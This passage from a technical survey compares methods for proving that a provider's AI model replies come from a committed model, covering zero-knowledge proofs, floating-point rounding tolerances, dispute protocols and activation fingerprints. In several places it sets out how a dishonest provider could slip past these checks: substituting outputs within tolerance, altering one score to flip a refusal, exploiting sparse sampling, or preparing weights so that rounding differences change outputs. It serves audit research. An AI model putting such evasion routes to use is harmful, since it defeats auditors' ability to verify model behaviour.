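It saves most of the work by checking the result instead of the steps. The server computes GELU with ordinary floating-point software and passes the result y to the next layer. For the proof, it also evaluates a polynomial f from a public table, in which each polynomial covers one interval. It proves that it used the right polynomial for the input x, without revealing which one, and that

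|y − f(x)| ≤ δ |f(x)|

Riasi and colleagues write that this proves nonlinear layers "without any loss of precision". That is true if the server is honest and carries the full-precision y forward, but a dishonest server can substitute any value that passes the check. For GELU, δ is 0.09, so at x = 2, where the correct value is 1.954, the circuit accepts anything from about 1.78 to 2.13. For the exponential and the inverse square root, δ is 0.009. An integer circuit with a fixed table accepts only one output for each input, so it is more precise than this method when the server is dishonest.

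Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server can deviate from the correct output within the 9% error bound, but their security proof treats the error check as if it forced the server to return the correct output.

Even an honestly generated ZIP proof would not match a language model's GPU run bit for bit, because GPUs usually multiply BF16 numbers and add the products in FP32. Double precision does not fully determine the result either. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires correct rounding for basic operations but not for functions such as the exponential. Two math libraries can therefore return GELU values that differ in the last digits for the same input.

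Riasi and colleagues tested ZIP on small models, using a 48-core server without a GPU. For LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 60,000 parameters, proving took 14 to 21 minutes, depending on the activation function, when the matrix products were also allowed a small tolerance. Without that tolerance, it took 40 to 47 minutes. A four-layer BERT with 11 million parameters took 37 hours to prove and 51 minutes to verify. The matrix products and other linear steps took 34.5 of the 37 hours, and ZIP's main technique speeds up the nonlinear steps, which are now the smaller part of the work. The researchers expect distributed proving and specialized hardware to cut the time by several orders of magnitude, but they have not tested this.

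A small BERT scored 85.65% on a sentiment task in double precision and 77.14% in fixed point. Careful fixed-point conversions of much larger models have lost far less accuracy, so the drop probably comes more from this particular encoding than from fixed-point arithmetic in general.

### A virtual machine with floating-point circuits

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose to prove the BF16 and FP32 operations that GPUs perform during training. They accept fixed-point substitutes for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that particular GPU operations took place. An auditor who wants to apply safety findings to a floating-point model has a similar reason to object to fixed-point substitutes.

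The proposed design uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine like SP1. Emulating one multiply-add in software would take about 1,000 processor cycles, so the design would add a precompile, which is a dedicated circuit for a frequent operation. The precompile would need an estimated 90 constraints, with 30 to 50 for the BF16 multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition to an FP32 running sum. Addition needs more constraints than multiplication here, unlike in the Boolean circuits, because a finite field can multiply two mantissas in one native operation.

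BF16 also makes activation functions easier to prove. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the output of GELU or SiLU for each one. The table has no range limit and no gaps between entries, but every entry must match what the GPU computes.

Most of the projected savings come from checking only a sample of the entries in each matrix product. To check an exact product C = AB, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than recomputing C. In floating point, C contains rounding errors, so the comparison fails even for an honest prover. The auditor would instead choose 4,605 random entries of each product, and the virtual machine would recompute them. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all the wrong ones is about 10⁻²⁰.

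Sampling can expose a training run that differs substantially from the declared one, but it offers little protection for a single reply. A dishonest developer could make a Qwen3 model refuse a request it would have complied with by changing one of its 151,936 final scores, and 4,605 random samples would include that score only 3% of the time. Always checking the highest scores would not be enough, because the developer could alter a few values in an earlier layer.

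Checking every multiply-add would be slow even with the precompile. At the assumed million constraints per second, one GPU would need about 7 hours to check one block of Qwen2.5-14B for a single token. Solberg's integer prover covers 4,096 tokens of a complete 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds.

Little of the proposed system exists. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic settings slow the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs (1.6 to 8.2%), and they benchmarked communication between GPUs. The other main figures are projections:

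- the constraint count, which they say could be anywhere from 50 to 150;
- the proving speed;
- the 7 hours that 1,024 GPUs would need for a sampled proof of one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model;
- the 36 months to a deployable proof of concept.

They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, because nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a full language model in native floating point. Proving inference would not require a proof of the backward pass.

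### Matrix units that do not follow the standard

The proposed precompile adds one product at a time and rounds each sum to the nearest FP32 number, but tensor cores work differently. *ZipServ* (2026) describes a typical instruction, which multiplies a 16-by-16 block of BF16 numbers by a 16-by-8 block and adds the result to a block of FP32 sums. According to Cankaya, an Nvidia A100 running that instruction adds eight products to the running sum at once. It aligns all nine numbers to the largest exponent, cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, adds what remains as integers and truncates the total to FP32.

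Suppose the running sum is 2²⁴ and each of the eight products is 1.5. The exact total is 2²⁴ + 12. FP32 numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart, so rounding after every addition turns each 1.5 into 2 and gives 2²⁴ + 16. The A100 keeps bits only down to the ones place here, so it truncates each 1.5 to 1 and gives 2²⁴ + 8. A circuit that rounds after every addition would therefore reject the A100's result even when the prover reports it honestly.

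Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this among their open problems. GPU families differ in how they order additions, round, and treat subnormal numbers, and each currently needs its own hand-built precompile. The A100's method of addition might be easier to prove than a chain of standard additions because it normalizes only once for every eight products, but writing the circuit requires knowing the exact rules.

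Vendors may not document these rules, so researchers infer them by testing the hardware. Cankaya used such findings to write an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. Most of the tests covered single attention or feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, and one covered a full pass through the model. This is good evidence that engineers can write the rules down, but the hardware could still behave differently on an untested input. An honest developer would then have no valid proof for that input.

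The GPU's units for exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots are harder to reproduce in a proof. Their results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya recorded the hardware's exponential for every 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. A lookup table covering all those inputs in a proof would be 256 times as large as the ones that made Yoon and colleagues' GPT-2 proofs 2.6 times slower. A practical circuit would therefore probably have to reproduce the unit's internal method.

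### What deterministic kernels change

Cankaya's experiments partly answer Solberg's objection that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs. With unmodified inference software, repeated runs were bit-identical when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. Under these conditions, runs differed only when they used a routine for integer-compressed weights, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Apart from such routines, floating-point inference is a function of the input and a short record of these conditions. Most of the conditions are fixed in advance, and recording the batch size takes one integer per pass through the model.

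An auditor who has the weights could use that record to rerun a reply and require an exact match, without a cryptographic proof. If the weights are secret, the developer would have to prove the computation under the recorded conditions. Batch-invariant kernels would help, because the developer might otherwise need a different circuit for each batch size. Their overhead may also fall. Cankaya cites a report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels.

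The developer must also fix the order in which GPUs combine their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that when GPUs in one server add up large arrays, the fastest method is not deterministic above 128 megabytes, and the deterministic settings lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth. This mainly affects training, because generating a reply one token at a time involves much smaller messages between GPUs.

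Deterministic kernels give the prover a single correct result to match, but they barely reduce proving time because the circuit still has to check the alignment and rounding in every sum.

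## Accepting a stated rounding tolerance

A proof has less to check if it does not have to reproduce every rounding step. With a tolerance-based check, the provider keeps serving its floating-point model, and a verifier tests whether each recorded result v lies within a published distance r of a reference value v̂:

|v − v̂| ≤ r

The reference is the result of the same operation, computed more precisely. For a matrix product, it can be an exact sum of integer products, which finite-field arithmetic can compute directly. The circuit then needs a range check only for the final comparison, not for each addition. The model does not have to be replaced with an integer version, but the check accepts a range of results instead of one.

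### Checking each step on its recorded input

Suppose a network's first layer multiplies its input by 1.25 and its second layer multiplies the result by 8. The served model rounds each result to one decimal place, so each rounding error is at most 0.05. For the input 1.3, the exact results are 1.625 and 13. The served model rounds 1.625 to 1.6, multiplies that by 8 and returns 12.8.

A verifier that compares only the final outputs sees a difference of 0.2. It has to allow a difference of 8 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45 to accept every honest run, because the second layer magnifies the first layer's error. A third layer like the second would raise the tolerance to 3.65.

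The verifier can instead check each layer on the input the served model recorded. The references are then 1.25 × 1.3 = 1.625 and 8 × 1.6 = 12.8, and the recorded results differ from them by 0.025 and 0. A tolerance of 0.05 is enough for both layers and any number of further layers, because each reference starts from the value the served model used. The verifier must also check that each layer's recorded output is the next layer's recorded input.

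Suppose the provider has compressed the second weight, changing it from 8 to 8.2. The model returns 13.1, which is closer to the exact 13 than the honest result was, so a comparison of final outputs accepts it. The check on the second layer rejects it, because 13.1 is 0.3 away from 12.8.

Checking each layer keeps the tolerance small, but errors still spread from one layer to the next. If both layers' results are off by the full tolerance, the final output can differ from the exact output by 0.45.

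In a real network, even a single layer is too large to check as one unit. Song calculated rigorous tolerances for whole layers of Qwen3-0.6B, and the median was about 10⁸⁸ times the change a layer makes to its input. A useful check therefore has to cover each matrix product and each attention step separately.

### TAO: tolerances and disputes

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for verifiers who can rerun the model. The system represents a model as a graph of 1,000 to 5,000 operators, such as matrix products and softmaxes, and gives each operator two tolerances.

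The theoretical tolerance follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Each basic operation has a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ for FP32. If a program adds n numbers one after another, then

|error| ≤ γ (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers of size 1, the bound is about 1. If the rounding errors are independent and average to zero, γ can be replaced by a factor of about 4u√n, which lowers the bound to about 0.06 and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. Yao and colleagues prefer this tighter bound, although an honestly computed result could occasionally exceed it.

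To set the empirical tolerance, the researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared each operator's outputs between GPUs. They recorded the percentiles of the differences, took the largest value of each percentile, and multiplied it by 3 as a safety margin. In Qwen3-8B, most differences between GPUs were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most theoretical bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

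TAO produces no proof unless someone disputes a reply:

1. The provider deposits money and publishes a hash that fixes the model, the prompt and the reply.
2. Anyone can rerun the model within a set period and open a dispute if the results differ by more than the empirical tolerance.
3. The provider splits the graph into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the tolerance, and they repeat this until one operator remains.
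4. Both sides now agree on that operator's input. If its output breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise a committee, which must have an honest majority, reruns the operator and votes using the empirical tolerance.

The loser of a dispute forfeits money. When each round halved the graph, disputes over the four test models took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run. The settings that TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. But all of these tests used FP32, and a provider that serves BF16 would need new, wider tolerances.

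None of 1,000 honest runs triggered a dispute. The researchers also searched for small changes inside three models that would alter the output while staying within the tolerances. No attempt succeeded against the empirical tolerances, but up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical ones, or up to 12.6% with the looser formula.

The perfect score against the empirical tolerances offers limited reassurance for a safety audit because the attempts aimed at tokens from across the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, these tokens started roughly 18 to 26 nats behind the top token. The permitted changes narrowed that gap by about 0.8 nats on average, or about 2 nats with tripled tolerances. A shift of that size could change the model's choice when the runner-up is close, as it may be in a borderline refusal. For near-ties, Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-breaking rule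 in advance, but they did not test one.

### Activation fingerprints

In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the activations with each reply, and a verifier reruns the model to check the fingerprint. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest values in the final layer and takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. According to *DiFR*, which proposes a competing method, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too loose to detect small deviations such as quantization.

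*DiFR*'s own fingerprint compresses the activations with random projections. It distinguished providers running 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly, using two output tokens. In a second method, the provider and the verifier share a sampling seed, so the verifier can predict each token without a fingerprint. More than 98% of the tokens matched the predictions in honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit model.

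Both methods set their tolerance from honest runs on approved hardware, so approving more GPU types makes the check less sensitive. With two types approved, the shared-seed method had trouble detecting a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A fingerprint shows that a text matches a set of activations, but *DiFR* points out that this does not prove the model's sampling procedure chose that text. To check whether a model really refused, an auditor would therefore need the shared-seed method, which checks the choice of each token.

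These methods require the verifier to have the weights, the full prompt and a trusted copy of the software, and the shared-seed method also requires the seed. With *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the verifier does not have to rerun the model. The provider commits to the activations and later reveals selected values, which adds about 1% to its computing time for LLaMA2. The commitment proves that a revealed value is the one the provider fixed earlier, but Baser and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish where the value came from. The verifier also receives the model, so the method is unsuitable when the weights must stay secret.

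### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next for providers that keep their weights and system prompts secret. Despite its name, it is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve.

Song objects that, with integer proofs, an honest provider has no valid proof of a reply once its floating-point model has chosen a different token from the integer function. Even if the two had a 99% chance of agreeing at each position, independently of the other positions, only about 5% of 300-token replies would match completely. The objection does not apply to a provider that serves the integer function itself, as Sable allows.

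In FlashProve-Next, the provider commits once to the weights in their deployed formats and to a set of rounding contracts. A rounding contract is a formula for the tolerance of one type of operator. For example, storing a number in BF16 may change it by at most one part in 256.

The tolerance formula has to account for the actual inputs, because a fixed percentage of the result would reject honest work. Suppose a sum has the terms 300 and −299, and the software rounds both to BF16 first. The rounding can change the sum by up to about 2.3, although the exact sum is only 1.

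While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. The provider later commits to this record, and a random challenge selects parts of it. For each selected part, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the output differs from a reference computed from the recorded input by no more than the tolerance. The record stores one step's output and the next step's input as a single entry, so the provider cannot give them different values.

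The provider has to accept some changes, although Song describes the serving software as unmodified. The contracts require FP32 partial sums, which PyTorch does not guarantee by default. With the default setting, 75% of the tested rows in two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. The stricter settings reduced throughput by 1 to 3%. The provider must also adopt Song's sampling rule, which slowed generation by another 4 to 7%. Recording the values slowed Qwen3-4B by 1 to 13%.

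With the right settings, no honest computation failed in Song's tests. Song first tested 392,928 blocks of computation from two small models, then about 1.85 million blocks and 1.96 million rows of other operations from five models with up to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence for ordinary text, but the first set of blocks came from only 12 prompts per model, and Song did not test inputs designed to cause large rounding errors.

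Calibration also exposed a mistake in one contract. For inputs below −88.7, the exponential in SiLU overflows in FP32 and the software returns exactly 0. The original contract did not allow for this, so Song widened it.

### What the sampling thresholds allow

FlashProve-Next checks a random sample, so a valid proof can still miss some violations. At the default thresholds, it shows that less than half of the committed computation, weighted by cost, was outside the tolerance, and that less than half of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule.

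If half of the computation is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider could privately generate many proofs and publish only one that passes, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The total chance of success is then at most 2⁻⁴¹, which leaves room for other errors within a target of 2⁻⁴⁰. The proof draws separate samples for processing the prompt, computing the reply and choosing the tokens. Lower thresholds need more samples:

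| Threshold | Samples of each kind | Total samples | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose the default to detect providers that save money by running a cheaper model, a substitution that affects most of the computation. In tests with 4-bit and FP8 versions of Qwen3-0.6B, every compressed matrix product fell outside the tolerance, and these products made up 68% of the total computation. The guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output.

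That exclusion matters more to a safety auditor than to a customer who wants the model they paid for. Whether a reply begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" depends on one token choice out of perhaps 300 in the reply. To cover that choice, the proof would have to check every token choice and the computation behind it.

Sampling creates the same difficulty for integer proofs. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and proved the first, the last and three of the other 161, chosen at random. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, an audit has a 1.9% chance of checking it, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same error to raise that chance to 95%. Their system also has a fidelity gap. Its fixed-point version of a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, chose the same token as the floating-point reference at only about 85% of positions.

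### Complete proofs and open problems

Song has produced complete proofs with the full number of samples only for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The first proof covered a sequence of 152 tokens with 315 samples. Producing it took about 65 minutes on one GPU, roughly 1,000 times as long as generating the text. A verifier could check the proof in 12 seconds.

A newer version takes about 9.5 minutes, or 103 times as long as generation. It uses 153 samples because the auditor supplies the random challenge after the provider commits to the record, which limits retries. The guarantee is weaker, with a failure probability of up to about one in a million, and Song has not finished proving that this version hides the weights. In a test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including one from a 4-bit copy of the model.

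For Qwen3-4B, Song proved a complete reply with only six samples. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the proof covers a single component, reveals some of the weights, and does not connect the computation to the reply the user received. Sable's integer proofs already cover every step of a 32-billion-parameter model, so tolerance-based proofs with hidden weights are well behind in scale. To keep the proving workload manageable, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies.

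Song used Lean to check much of the protocol's mathematics, but nobody has formally linked those results to the program that builds the circuits. The rounding contracts do not yet cover some newer forms of attention, and hardware other than the tested GPUs would need its own calibration.

### Tolerance or exact match in a safety audit

A bit-exact proof shows that a committed function gives one particular reply to a prompt. If the provider serves that function, the auditor learns something definite about what users receive. A tolerance-based proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that mostly stayed close to the committed model and led to the reply. This is a weaker statement, but users keep the floating-point model at its original quality, and earlier benchmarks and safety tests of that model still apply.

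Song states that two runs within the tolerance may produce different tokens. A proven refusal therefore shows only that the model refused in one valid run, and another might comply. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the test on different hardware and asking for the margin at the decisive token. Ordinary rounding differences should matter little for an average over many prompts, since they mostly affect near-ties.

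Tolerance-based checks work well for monitoring whether a provider still serves the model that passed an audit. The likely violation is a switch to a cheaper model, which changes most of the computation and is easy to detect with a few hundred samples. These checks are less suitable when a conclusion depends on a single reply.

Rounding tolerances are also a poor choice if the auditor suspects the developer of deception. Song cites research showing that a developer can prepare weights so that harmless rounding differences between software systems lead to different outputs. The auditor's run and a user's run could then both stay within the tolerance while only one of them misbehaves. A bit-exact function prevents this because every correct run gives the same result.

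An auditor who is allowed to hold the weights can avoid the choice by reproducing served replies bit for bit under the conditions Cankaya identified.
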